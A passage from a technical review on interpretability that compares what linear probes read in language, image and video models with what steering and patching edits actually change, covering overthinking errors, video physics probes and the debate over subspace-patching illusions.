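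A linear probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6 per cent accuracy, only slightly better than the 66.7 per cent from always choosing the more common class. The abstract lists 71.6 per cent as balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, but the detailed results give a balanced accuracy of 62.3 per cent. Another probe distinguished overthinking from correct answers with 81.5 per cent accuracy.

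Liu tried 29 versions of steering on the model, varying the direction, the layers and the strength. None reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. In one typical version, steering corrected 32.0 per cent of the wrong answers but made 17.4 per cent of the right ones wrong. Because the model had more right answers than wrong ones to begin with, about 140 questions changed in each direction, and accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points. Steering along a direction common to all types of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

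The probe's confidence on a question was also uncorrelated with the effect of steering on that question (r = −0.002). If the probe had measured the cause of the error, and steering had acted on that cause, steering should have helped more where the signal was stronger.

To explain the failure, Liu measured how much the overthinking direction has in common with other errors. Let v be the direction from the average overthinking error to the average correct answer, and let p be its projection onto the average of the directions for three types of error. Then

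specificity = ‖v − p‖² / ‖v‖²

The specificity was 0.119, so about 88 per cent of v lay along the shared direction. The direction that makes the model refuse harmful requests scored 0.999, and steering along it did change refusals. Liu suggests that low specificity indicates entanglement, meaning the error signal shares its direction with computation the model needs for the task.

By itself, this measure is weak evidence of entanglement. It shows that overthinking resembles other errors, but not which computations the model performs along the shared direction. A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions would also score close to 1, so a high score is not enough for steering to work. The comparison also favours refusal, because refusal was not among the directions averaged. When Liu included refusal in the average, its score fell to 0.851 and the overthinking score rose to 0.335.

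Erasing the direction gives more direct evidence. When Liu projected out v at layer 16, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, as 131 wrong answers became right and 177 right answers became wrong. On a subset of 300 questions, erasing v lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while erasing each of ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average and never lowered it by more than 2. The method removes only the difference of averages, which makes it a simpler projection than LEACE, the name used in the abstract.

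### Unused, entangled or badly steered

When a probe can detect an error but steering cannot correct it, there are three possible explanations. The model may not use the error signal, the signal may be entangled with other computation, or the steering method may be too weak to exploit a signal that the model does use.

Erasing the overthinking direction lowers Llama's accuracy, which shows that the model uses something in that direction, but this may not be the part that identifies overthinking. A direction can affect the output even when part of it has no effect, as with the probe that put half its weight on an unused number. A better test would be to erase only the 12 per cent that is specific to overthinking. If accuracy stayed the same, the model would probably not depend on that part.

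The error signal may also be a result of the mistake. Liu's main probe reads the hidden state after the model has finished its answer. A probe that reads the state before the answer begins had a balanced accuracy of only 54.4 per cent (chance is 50). If the signal appears mostly as the model makes the error, it may come too late to prevent that error, although the model could still use it later in the same answer.

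Entanglement would explain why steering spoils about as many answers as it corrects. But Liu points out that the data fit another explanation equally well, that correct reasoning itself requires the direction. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would need an edit that changes the error signal without changing the model's other computation.

The steering changed between 38 and 56 per cent of answers in the three versions where Liu checked this, so it was not too weak to have an effect. It may have been too crude, since it added the same vector for every question. A small neural network that adjusted each hidden state individually did better, correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct ones wrong, an improvement of 2.8 points (p = 0.025). The failure was therefore partly due to the steering method. However, the network learned to move states towards the average for correct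 answers, so its success does not show that the model uses the signal the probe reads.

In two further studies, *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) and *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026), a probe succeeded but steering along a single direction did not. Ding and Zhang asked models questions whose premises contradict common sense, for example that smoking prevents lung cancer. Probes recovered the answer that followed from the premises at least 96.9 per cent of the time, while the models gave it 35 to 52.5 per cent of the time.

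In Qwen2.5-7B, one direction in the hidden state separates pairs of questions with opposite answers. Erasing it removed 96 per cent of the difference between the model's output distributions for the two questions, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect. Yet steering the model by changing the hidden state's value along this direction moved accuracy by at most 2.5 points. The weak effect of steering therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the direction.

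Replacing the entire hidden state at layer 27 with one from a matching common-sense question corrected 57 per cent of 42 wrong answers. This shows that a larger edit can succeed where a change along one direction fails. But the model has only 28 layers, so a state from layer 27 may already contain the other question's answer, and the replacement may just have copied that answer.

### Open and settled losses

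Walsh and Barkett studied the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risks after an open loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, than after a settled one. They gave Gemma 3 4B pairs of prompts that described the same kind of outcome as open or settled, and used 756 pairs to find a direction at layer 18. On another 756 pairs, the settled version scored higher along this direction 91.1 per cent of the time. On 324 pairs that asked the model to choose a bet or an investment risk, the settled version scored higher 80.6 per cent of the time.

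Steering along the direction had little effect on those choices. On a scale from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, steering towards "settled" at a strength of 50 raised the average bet by 7.24 francs, and steering equally far towards "open" raised it by 11.80. The median change was zero both times. Pairs with a larger difference along the direction also didn't show a larger difference in bets (r = 0.072).

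Walsh and Barkett argue that weak steering is an unlikely explanation, because even weak steering should move bets in opposite directions when its sign changes. But random variation can hide the reversal if the effect is small enough, and a second test makes this plausible. Walsh and Barkett steered the model while it classified each outcome as realized or still on paper. It classified 14.0 per cent as realized without steering, 19.8 per cent when steered towards "settled" and 12.0 per cent when steered towards "open". Accuracy stayed close to 50 per cent. The test is only a rough check because some prompts repeated the instructions by mistake, but it suggests that the steering barely changed even the judgement it should have affected most directly.

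The failure to change bets therefore cannot show that the model ignores whether a loss is settled. A stronger test would take pairs of prompts that normally lead to different bets and swap their full hidden states at layer 18, at every corresponding position. If the bets changed, the model would be using some difference between those states, and the researchers could look for a smaller part of the states that has the same effect. If the bets stayed the same, the difference between them would have to depend on information the swap left in place.

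## Video models: physical quantities in the activations and in the film

When an edit is meant to move an object or reverse a rolling ball, a program outside the model can measure the result in the picture. Some experiments on image and video models do this. Others use a probe to assess the result, which is weaker evidence.

### Depth and foreground in an image model

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) asked whether Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, represents the layout of the scene it is generating. The version they studied learned from flat images without depth information. It works on a latent, a compressed version of the image, and a second network, the variational autoencoder (VAE), converts between latents and images.

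They generated images in 15 denoising steps and labelled them with two outside programs, one that marks the foreground object and one that estimates depth. They then trained linear probes on 246 images and tested them on 371. For the foreground, they compared the predicted region A with the labelled region B:

Dice = 2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

A Dice score of 1 means that the regions match exactly, and 0 means that they do not overlap.

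| Hidden states | Denoising step | Foreground (Dice, higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Denoising network | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Denoising network with random weights | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| VAE | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| VAE | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

By step 5, the probes could find the foreground object almost as well as at the end, although a person looking at the decoded image would still see mostly noise.

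To test whether the network uses this layout, Chen and colleagues shifted the mask of the foreground object by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction, in images 512 pixels wide. They adjusted the hidden states by gradient steps until the probe output the new mask, as in the first Othello-GPT experiments. They made the edit during the first five denoising steps and kept the prompt and the starting noise the same.

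The outside program then located the object in the new image. The object it found had a median overlap of 0.69 with the shifted mask, compared with 0.46 for the object in the original image. The 0.46 is well above zero because a large object overlaps its own shifted outline. A similar edit to the depth map reduced the median error against the new map from 1.02 to 0.63.

The comparison image was unedited, so the experiment has no control for the effect of disturbing the network by the same amount. But a random disturbance would be unlikely to move the object to the requested place, so the result is good evidence that the later computation uses what the probe reads. However, gradient edits may produce hidden states that no prompt would.

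Chen and colleagues also found that edits late in denoising could not effectively move the object, even though the probes were most accurate then. By that stage, the partly denoised latent probably fixes the object's position.

### Running a video backwards

A video model produces hidden states as it generates a video. But training a probe for physical plausibility requires hidden states for existing videos in which it is known whether something impossible happens. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) obtains them by reverse sampling, which runs the sampler from the finished video back to noise.

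The three models they tested, WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B, compress each video into a latent Z. Time here runs from noise at t = 0 to a clean latent at t = 1. The network computes a velocity v, and the sampler moves the latent along it in small steps of size Δ:

Z_{t+Δ} = Z_t + Δ · v(Z_t, t)

Reversing a step exactly would require the velocity at Z_t, which is the point the sampler is trying to find. Reverse sampling uses the velocity at the known point instead:

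Z_t ≈ Z_{t+Δ} − Δ · v(Z_{t+Δ}, t + Δ)

Suppose the latent is a single number and its velocity equals its value. A step of 0.1 takes it from 1 to 1.1, and the reversed step takes it to 1.1 − 0.11 = 0.99. With a step of 0.01, it returns to 0.9999. The error per step is a hundred times smaller, but covering the same interval takes ten times as many steps, so the total error falls by a factor of about ten.

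Esmati and colleagues worked back from each video to noise in 100 steps, recording the hidden states along the way. Generating from that noise reproduced the original video with minor flaws.

The videos came from IntPhys and InfLevel, two benchmarks that pair possible events with impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. The researchers averaged each layer's hidden states over all positions and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds apart. The probes on WAN averaged 81.27 per cent accuracy halfway between noise and video. Probes on the ViT-L version of V-JEPA 2, a network trained to predict the representation of hidden parts of a video, reached 71.36 per cent. Linear probes on the clean latent scored 50 per cent, which is chance. Esmati and colleagues concluded that the denoising network itself constructs the signal.

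The lead over V-JEPA 2 depends partly on averaging the scores over layers. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* that probes on V-JEPA 2 stay near chance for the first third of the network and then rise to about 85 to 95 per cent on IntPhys. An average that includes those early layers understates what its best layers contain. WAN's best layer reached 88.90 per cent. On the harder IntPhys 2, all the models scored between roughly 55 and 68 per cent, and the video generators had no overall advantage.

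Besides plausibility, the probes recovered physical quantities. In simple animations of a ball flying along a curve, they recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly from all three generators, and its starting velocity slightly less well from WAN than from the other two.

It is less clear how closely the reversed path must follow the model's own path. When the path was reversed in 20 steps instead of 100, the recovered noise still reproduced the video fairly well, but probe accuracy on WAN fell from 82 to 57 per cent. A more accurate solver restored part of the lost accuracy. Esmati and colleagues take this to mean that the physical information depends on the exact path. However, *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, discussed below, decodes speed and gravity after adding random noise to a video, which puts the latent off that path. The exact path therefore seems to matter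 only for some readings.

### Adding noise to one layer at a time

To find out which layers affect plausibility, Esmati and colleagues generated videos while disturbing one layer, or block, at a time. They replaced its output h with

h̃ = h + α · σ(h) · ε

where ε is random noise, σ(h) is the standard deviation of the hidden state at each position, and α is 0.5. They applied the noise at every denoising step and compared the result with a video generated from the same starting noise without the disturbance.

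| Model | Number of blocks | Most readable block | Blocks where noise had the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAN-1.3B | 30 | 22 | 0 to 8, with a peak around 3 to 5 |
| CogVideoX-2B | 30 | 21 | The first few, with a partial recovery late in the network |
| LTX-2B | 28 | 17 | Early and late blocks, less in between |

In all three models, plausibility was easiest to read in different blocks from those where noise had its largest effect. Esmati and colleagues suggest that the network establishes physical structure early and carries it forward, and that this structure becomes linearly readable only later.

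However, a probe picks out one property, while the noise damages everything a block computes, including colours, outlines and textures. Noise in an early block also passes through many more layers before it reaches the output. The experiment shows that early blocks matter more to the result, but not that the signal at WAN's block 22 is unused. Testing that would require changing only the direction that the plausibility probe reads at block 22.

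### When a probe judges the outcome

Esmati and colleagues did not measure plausibility in the generated videos directly. They ran each video backwards through the undisturbed network, applied the trained probe to the hidden states, and computed

surprise = logit(implausible) − logit(plausible)

The effect of disturbing a block is the surprise for the disturbed video minus the surprise for the undisturbed one. A positive effect means that the probe's reading moved towards "implausible", but the film may still show nothing impossible.

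Noise in block 3 might make a video flicker while the ball in it still rolls behind a screen and comes out on the other side. The probe was trained on clean benchmark videos, so the flicker may raise or lower its score even though the ball's motion is still plausible. An object could also vanish without affecting the score. Reverse sampling may follow the model's path less closely for a damaged video, which makes the score more uncertain. Esmati and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may inherit the probe's biases and that their results are mostly correlational.

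A useful control would be to degrade the finished, undisturbed video until it looks as bad as the disturbed one, then score it the same way. If surprise rose equally, visual damage would explain the effect. Tracking the objects or asking people to judge the videos would avoid the probe. Chen and colleagues avoided it by locating the moved objects with an outside program.

### Comparing a model with its own estimate

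The claim that video models "know more than they show" resembles the claim that image models have hidden capabilities, but the evidence for it comes from probe readout rather than new outputs. The probes read hidden states for existing videos, not for the models' own failed generations, so they do not directly show a model representing the physics correctly while generating a video that gets it wrong.

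A diffusion model also shows more than its final output. At every denoising step, one can compute its current estimate of the clean result. If the model predicts the noise ε̂ in a noisy sample x_t, rearranging the noising formula gives

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, argues that this estimate is the right baseline for claims about hidden knowledge. The model computes x̂_0 from its hidden states and its other inputs, so the estimate cannot contain information about the result that those lack. A probe on the hidden states may still beat a probe on the estimate simply because the information is easier to read there. To show that something is hidden, the hidden states must improve on the best available reading of the estimate:

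gain = R²(estimate and hidden state) − R²(estimate alone)

R² is the share of the variation that a prediction explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions only as accurate as always guessing the average.

Ghorbani tested this on MDM and MotionDiffuse, two models that turn a sentence into several seconds of human movement. Their outputs consist of joint positions, so a program can calculate the physics exactly. Dynamic balance measures how far the body's centre of mass, adjusted for its velocity, lies inside or outside the area supported by the feet. The fall rate comes from fitting a curve to the height of the centre of mass during a jump:

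height = a_0 + a_1 · t + a_2 · t²

fall rate = −2 · a_2

At first, MDM's activations seemed to contain more information about the balance of the final motion than its estimate did. A fifth of the way through denoising, a linear probe on the best layer predicted balance with an R² of 0.838, compared with 0.723 for a linear probe on the estimate and 0.783 for balance calculated directly from the estimate. Ghorbani then allowed nonlinear readouts and tuned them equally carefully for the activations and the estimate. The table gives the results for a version of MDM with 50 denoising steps.

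| Property of the final motion | Estimate alone | Layer alone | Both | Gain from the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic balance (R²) | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.889 | 0.000 |
| In flight or not (AUC) | 0.976 | 0.971 | 0.972 | −0.004 |
| Fall rate of jumps (R²) | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 | 0.077 |

AUC is the probability that a frame in flight scores higher than a frame on the ground, so 0.5 is chance. For balance and flight, the gap closes. No model gained more than 0.01 from any layer. For balance, a planted signal worth only 0.005 in R² produced a clear gain, so an insensitive method is unlikely to explain the missing gain.

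The gap remains for the fall rate of jumps. The gain was 0.076 in a second version of MDM, with 1,000 steps. It persisted in frames where the estimate already showed the body in the air, and access to the prompt did not explain it. The gain was only 0.025 in MotionDiffuse. Ghorbani refitted the readouts twice with different data splits, and the gain was 0.022 in one refit and zero in the other.

Even in MDM, the layers' advantage over the estimate is temporary. It fell to 0.043 at 40 per cent of denoising and below 0.02 at 60 per cent, and it has to disappear by the end, when the estimate becomes the final motion. For about two fifths of the process, MDM's layers contain some information about how fast a body will fall that Ghorbani could not read from the estimate, though a stronger readout might find it there. Ghorbani did not test whether the model uses this information.

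### A latent that only seemed empty

The same reasoning applies to the 50 per cent accuracy on the clean video latent. In reverse sampling, the network computes every hidden state from that latent and the prompt. Unless the prompt reveals whether the event is possible, the information that probes find in the hidden states must already be in the latent, in a form that linear probes could not read.

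Ghorbani reproduced the test on IntPhys with the VAE of Wan 2.1, the family that includes WAN-1.3B. Linear readouts of the latent chose the possible video from a pair 50 to 55 per cent of the time. Ghorbani then divided each frame into a 4 by 4 grid and computed the size of the change in each region from one frame to the next. A linear readout of these sizes chose correctly 77.9 per cent of the time, or 79.6 per cent when it also used the original values for each region.

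A simplified case shows why the absolute value of a change can matter. Suppose one number in the latent drops from 1 to 0 when an object vanishes and rises from 0 to 1 when one appears, so the changes are −1 and +1. A linear probe cannot score both changes higher than no change, because any weight that raises one score lowers the other. The absolute change is 1 in both cases and 0 when nothing happens. Averaging a latent over time loses even more information, because the average doesn't depend on the order of the frames.

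Ghorbani's readout was 62.1 per cent accurate when applied to one video at a time, well below the 81.27 per cent that Esmati and colleagues report for WAN across their two benchmarks. The denoising network may therefore make plausibility much easier to read out. This is different from claiming that the network creates information its input lacks.

### Speed, momentum and gravity

In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) probed for measured quantities instead of a yes-or-no judgement. They used a physics simulator to make 200 videos each of a rolling ball, two colliding balls and a ball flying through the air. They studied larger models than Esmati and colleagues: Wan 2.1 (14 billion parameters), CogVideoX-1.5 (5 billion) and Open-Sora 2.0 (11 billion). All three generate a video from a first frame and a prompt.

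They encoded each video, added a chosen amount of noise and passed it through the network once, rather than running the sampler backwards. The network also received the true first frame and an empty prompt. They then averaged the hidden states either over every position in the video (the global average) or over only a disc around the ball, which contains 1 to 2 per cent of the positions (the local average). The simulator supplied the ball's location.

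The table gives R², averaged over layers, when the signal and the noise are equally strong. The input baseline is a linear probe on the noisy latent and the first frame, using the same disc.

| Quantity and source | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a rolling ball, local | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Speed, global | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Speed, input baseline | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
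| Total momentum of two balls, local | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Total momentum, global | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Total momentum, input baseline | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Gravity, local | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Gravity, global | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Gravity, input baseline | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Much of what the probes read about speed was also linearly readable from the input. The clearest contrast was gravity, which was hard to read from the input but easy to read from the hidden states around the ball. For momentum, probes reading the discs around the balls did no better on Open-Sora's hidden states than on its input.

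Some of these quantities are hard to separate. The simulator gave every ball the same density, so a larger ball was also heavier, and a probe could estimate mass from apparent size. The magnitude of momentum also correlated with kinetic energy (r = 0.85), so an accurate momentum probe does not show that the model represents momentum as a separate quantity.

Gravity can't be read from a still picture because it affects how velocity changes over time. Yet the hidden states around the ball at a single latent time step predicted gravity with an R² of 0.41 to 0.81, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 for the same part of the clean latent. The network must have combined information from several moments and stored it in the hidden states around the ball.

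Ghorbani's argument limits what these comparisons show. At the highest noise level, the signal had one ten-thousandth of the noise's power, and a linear probe on the input performed at chance. In some of the models, the hidden states still revealed a rolling ball's speed and direction. The network computed those states from the noisy latent and the first frame, so these inputs already contained the information in a form the linear probe missed. Kneifl and colleagues also did not compare the hidden states with the model's estimate of the clean video. Their results show that the network makes gravity easy to read from its hidden states, but not that its output lacks this information.

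The probes partly transferred to new scenes. Kneifl and colleagues replaced the ball with a can, changed the floor, moved the camera or added more balls, while keeping the weights of the local probes fixed. Without further correction, the predictions were often badly scaled. Correcting their scale and offset using ten videos of the new scene gave a median R² of 0.876 for Wan and 0.905 for CogVideoX, but only 0.295 for Open-Sora.

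### Turning a rolling ball around

To test for causal influence, Kneifl and colleagues tried to reverse the direction of a rolling ball. They used a neutral prompt describing a ball that leaves through the left or right edge of the frame, and chose 52 seeds for which the ball rolled left without steering. They then generated the videos again from the same seeds, steering one layer's activations toward rightward motion during the first 10 of 40 denoising steps.

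The steering vectors came from a probe trained on hidden states at full resolution, without any averaging. This probe has a separate vector d_s for every position s in the video, and the edit rotates each hidden state h_s part of the way towards it:

h_s ← [sin((1 − α)θ) / sin θ] · h_s + [sin(αθ) / sin θ] · d_s

θ is the angle between h_s and d_s, and α is the strength of the edit. If the two vectors are at right angles and α is 0.25, the new state is 0.92 · h_s + 0.38 · d_s.

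An outside program tracked the ball in each finished video and classified its motion as left, right or unclear. For comparison, the researchers also generated videos with the steering reversed, and unsteered videos from a prompt that asked for the ball to leave through the right edge.

| Result | Wan 2.1 (%) | CogVideoX-1.5 (%) | Open-Sora 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls right after steering to the right | 45 | 35 | 31 |
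| Rolls right after a prompt for the right edge | 30 | 1.7 | 4 |
| Rolls right after steering to the left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Still classified as rolling left after steering to the left | 77 | 50 | 33 |

This is stronger evidence of causal influence than a change in a probe's score, because the seeds were the same and the tracker measured the film itself. In CogVideoX and Open-Sora, steering produced a motion that the prompt rarely produced. In Wan, the difference between 45 and 30 per cent is about eight videos and could be due to chance. The percentages are also slightly uncertain, since one video in 52 would be 1.9 per cent, not 1.7.

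Reversed steering made 0 per cent of the balls roll right, which shows that the sign of the edit matters. But these balls already rolled left, so an edit in that direction was unlikely to turn them round. It also left many videos without a clear leftward motion, including two thirds of those from Open-Sora, so edits of this strength can evidently disrupt the film as well as change the ball's direction. Adding random vectors of the same size at the same positions would test how often disruption alone makes a ball roll right.

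The probe may also have found the ball's location rather than its direction. A ball that rolls right usually ends up on the right side of the frame, so a probe with a separate vector for each position can predict direction from where the ball appears in later frames. Steering along those vectors might then change the ball's path by making the network more likely to draw a ball on the right. Swapping hidden states between balls that pass through the same place in opposite directions could help distinguish these explanations.

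### Why averaged probes read well but steer badly

The accurate probes in the earlier table used averaged hidden states, but averaged directions did not steer the ball. Weak edits had no clear effect, and stronger ones made the picture smear, shift or collapse before the ball turned.

Suppose a video has 100 positions and the ball occupies 3 of them. The ideal edit adds a vector of length 1 at each of those 3 positions and nothing elsewhere, so its total squared length is 3. The average of the 100 vectors has length 0.03, and adding it everywhere gives a total squared length of 100 · 0.03² = 0.09, which is 3 per cent of the ideal edit's. Kneifl and colleagues report about the same fraction for a direction based on the motion in generated videos. Multiplying the average by about 33 would restore length 1 at the ball's positions, but it would also change the 97 background positions by the same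 amount.

A probe can work with averaged activations because the average only has to differ between videos. Steering has to make the right change in the right place, so an edit limited to the ball might work better. However, the ball's path is not known while the model is still generating the video. The simulator provided that path for the probes, but steering would need a way to track the ball during denoising.

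The high R² values came from averaged directions in the hidden states, but the successful edits used different directions, from the full-resolution probe. The edits therefore don't show that the network uses the averaged directions.

### From direction to gravity

Kneifl and colleagues did not obtain a working steering vector for gravity. Their accurate gravity probes relied on averages, and full-resolution probes for quantities other than direction failed with the available data. Wan's latent has 21 time steps with 30 by 52 positions each, or 32,760 positions, and a full-resolution probe needs a long vector of weights for each position. The 200 videos per scenario were enough to find a usable direction for left versus right, but not for finer differences.

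Reversing a rolling ball changes which side of the frame it moves towards, while a small change in gravity alters the curvature of a ball's path. The right edit for gravity at each position would depend on where the ball started and how fast it was moving, so one set of vectors might not work for every video.

Findings from video encoders, which represent videos but do not generate them, give another reason not to generalise from one physical quantity to another. Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 represents the direction of motion across dozens of dimensions and that changing it requires a coordinated edit. These dimensions were nearly orthogonal to those that separated possible from impossible events. If video generators are organised similarly, control over direction would be little evidence about whether they use gravity or plausibility.

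No edit so far has adequately tested whether the gravity signal affects the film, so the failure to steer gravity is not evidence that it has no effect. A better test would change the signal at the ball's positions, in both directions and by amounts that occur in ordinary videos. A tracker could then measure the ball's height in each film, and Ghorbani's curve fit would give its fall rate. If the fall rate rose and fell with the edit while the ball's horizontal speed and appearance stayed the same, that would show that the gravity signal itself affects how the ball falls.

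## When steering works and still misleads

An edit can change a network's output exactly as an experimenter predicts and still mislead the experimenter about how the network works. The risk is greatest when a program searches for a direction that produces the desired output, because it may find one that the network never uses without the edit.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen in subspace patching. Instead of replacing a whole hidden state h with the state h′ from another run, this method replaces only the part of h that lies along a chosen direction v of length 1:

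h_patched = h + (v · h′ − v · h) · v

### A pathway that is normally idle

Suppose a property s of the input is +1 or −1, and a network computes the hidden state (h1, h2, h3) = (s, s, 0). Its output is a single logit, 2·h2 + 3·h3. Only h2 carries s to the output, because the logit does not depend on h1. Changing h3 would change the logit, but the network always sets h3 to 0.

An experimenter patches the direction v = (1, 0, 1)/√2 from a run with s = −1 into a run with s = +1. Since v · h′ = −1/√2 in the first run and v · h = 1/√2 in the second, the patch adds −√2 · v = (−1, 0, −1). This changes the second run's state from (1, 1, 0) to (0, 1, −1) and lowers the logit from 2 to −1.

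| Patched from the run with s = −1 | New state | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| h1 | (−1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| h3 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| h1 and h3 | (−1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| The direction (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (0, 1, −1) | −1 |
| h2 | (1, −1, 0) | −2 |

The patch takes the difference in h1 between the two runs and writes part of it into h3. Replacing h1 and h3 completely has no effect, but replacing only one direction within them reverses the answer. A probe along this direction would also read s without error, since v · h = s/√2. Probing and steering therefore both pick out this direction, even though it carries no information to the output in normal operation.

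### Two names and a bottle of milk

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the earlier one about Mary, John and the bottle of milk. Wang and colleagues had already found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer 8, the part of the layer that processes each position separately, sits between these two groups of heads. Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task.

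Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction v using distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts v by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect. The patch came from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order and was meant to make the model answer "John" instead of "Mary". Before the patch, the correct name's logit was higher than the other name's by 3.5 on average, a gap equivalent to odds of about 33 to 1.

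They also split each direction into an inert part, which doesn't affect later computation, and the rest. The MLP computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions are inert. For comparison, they patched the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. In that case, they counted a part as inert if it doesn't affect three of the name-copying heads.

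| What they patched | Lead removed (%) | Answers switched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8.0 | 0.0 |
| Fitted direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without its inert part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Fitted direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same direction without its inert part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

The MLP results resemble the three-number example. Patching the whole component slightly increased the correct name's lead, while patching one direction removed almost half of that lead. Most of the single-direction effect depended on the direction's inert part. In the residual stream, the effect of patching the direction did not depend on its inert part. That direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the name-copying heads are most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

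The test sentences used new names, objects and wording, so overfitting does not explain the result for the MLP. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. A successful patch in this MLP is therefore poor evidence of anything the MLP learned.

### Whether the effect is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call such a result an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the group that developed DAS, disagree. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they point out that networks often spread information over many numbers. Real inputs make activations vary in many directions, including some that later layers ignore, so even a genuine direction will usually have an inert part. On this view, the patching result reflects a distributed representation.

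They also argue that removing the inert part is an unfair test. In a three-number network from Makelov and colleagues' own paper, the direction that both sides consider genuine keeps only 20 per cent of its effect without its inert part.

That figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define the test as patching along the line through that part, which means rescaling it to length 1. The genuine direction then keeps its full effect, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would weaken it further. But the misleading direction also passes the test, because in a network with a single output, only one line affects the output, and the remaining part of every direction lies on it. In the example above, this is the line through (0, 2, 3), and patching along it always gives a logit of −2, so such a small network can't show whether the test is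 fair.

Makelov and colleagues accept that the same arithmetic allows another description. Let p = (h1 + h3)/√2 and q = (h1 − h3)/√2. The logit is then

2·h2 + (3/√2)·p − (3/√2)·q

When s = +1, p contributes 1.5 to the logit and q contributes −1.5. On real inputs, p never changes without q, and changing both has no effect on the logit. The patch changes only p's contribution, from 1.5 to −1.5, which lowers the logit by 3. One could therefore say that p and q both carry s and that the network normally cancels them out. Taken literally, the definition of a causal driver includes p, because switching p alone between its two natural values changes the logit, even though this never happens on real inputs.

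Makelov and colleagues give three reasons for thinking the idle pathway is the better explanation in GPT-2. First, the direction exists even with random weights. Second, strong signals that cancel almost exactly are unlikely to be common. Third, they expect to find such a direction in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, although most MLPs seem to play little part in any one task. They acknowledge that they are treating MLPs and attention heads as natural units, and that the direction could look meaningful in a description that mixed their activations.

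Wu and colleagues also question the size of the effect. A patch that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of its lead without changing the answer. They prefer to count switched answers, and regard a rate of 4 per cent as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their earlier study of the language model Alpaca, the corresponding figure was about 85 per cent. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components often share a signal, so three with effects of this size could together switch the answer.

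Wu and colleagues' own experiments on GPT-2 switched about 4 per cent of answers at the MLP and 70 per cent at the residual stream, close to the original results. They also found a signal that really is distributed across attention heads. Patching a direction in the combined output of layer 8's heads switched 48 per cent of answers, but patching any one head switched none, and patching the two most important heads together switched fewer than 20 per cent.

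The two groups therefore agree that the MLP contributes little to this task. The results for the heads support Wu and colleagues' general point that a distributed signal can be genuine, but they don't show that the MLP contains one. The experiment with random weights is strong evidence that the direction fitted in the MLP is not part of what the model learned.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Makelov and colleagues found a more extreme version of the same pattern in GPT2-XL. For pairs of facts such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they fitted a direction in one MLP that made the model give the other landmark's city. The effect disappeared when they removed the inert part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP had almost no effect.

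Wu and colleagues object that this experiment fitted and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model answer "Rome", and many directions could do that. They would instead fit one direction to many facts and test it on others. Their objection is a good reason not to conclude that the direction represents a landmark's location. But Makelov and colleagues wanted to show that a successful patch does not show where the network stores a fact, and a direction that works for only one pair also supports that point.

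The result may also explain why ROME, a method for editing facts, can work in layers that do not appear to store the fact, as Hase and colleagues had found. ROME replaces an MLP's output matrix W with W + a·bᵀ, where a and b are vectors, so for an activation x the edit adds (b · x)·a to the output. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits with edits along a single direction, which came close to ROME in layers 20 to 35. Without the inert part, the approximate edits had almost no effect. ROME can therefore work by activating an otherwise idle pathway, so a successful edit is not evidence of where the model stored the original fact, though this doesn't matter to someone who only wants to change the model's answer.

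### Function vectors

A function vector is a steering direction that makes a language model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. Researchers compute it by subtracting the average hidden state on prompts without worked examples from the average on prompts with them. They then add it to the hidden state at the end of a new prompt that has no examples.

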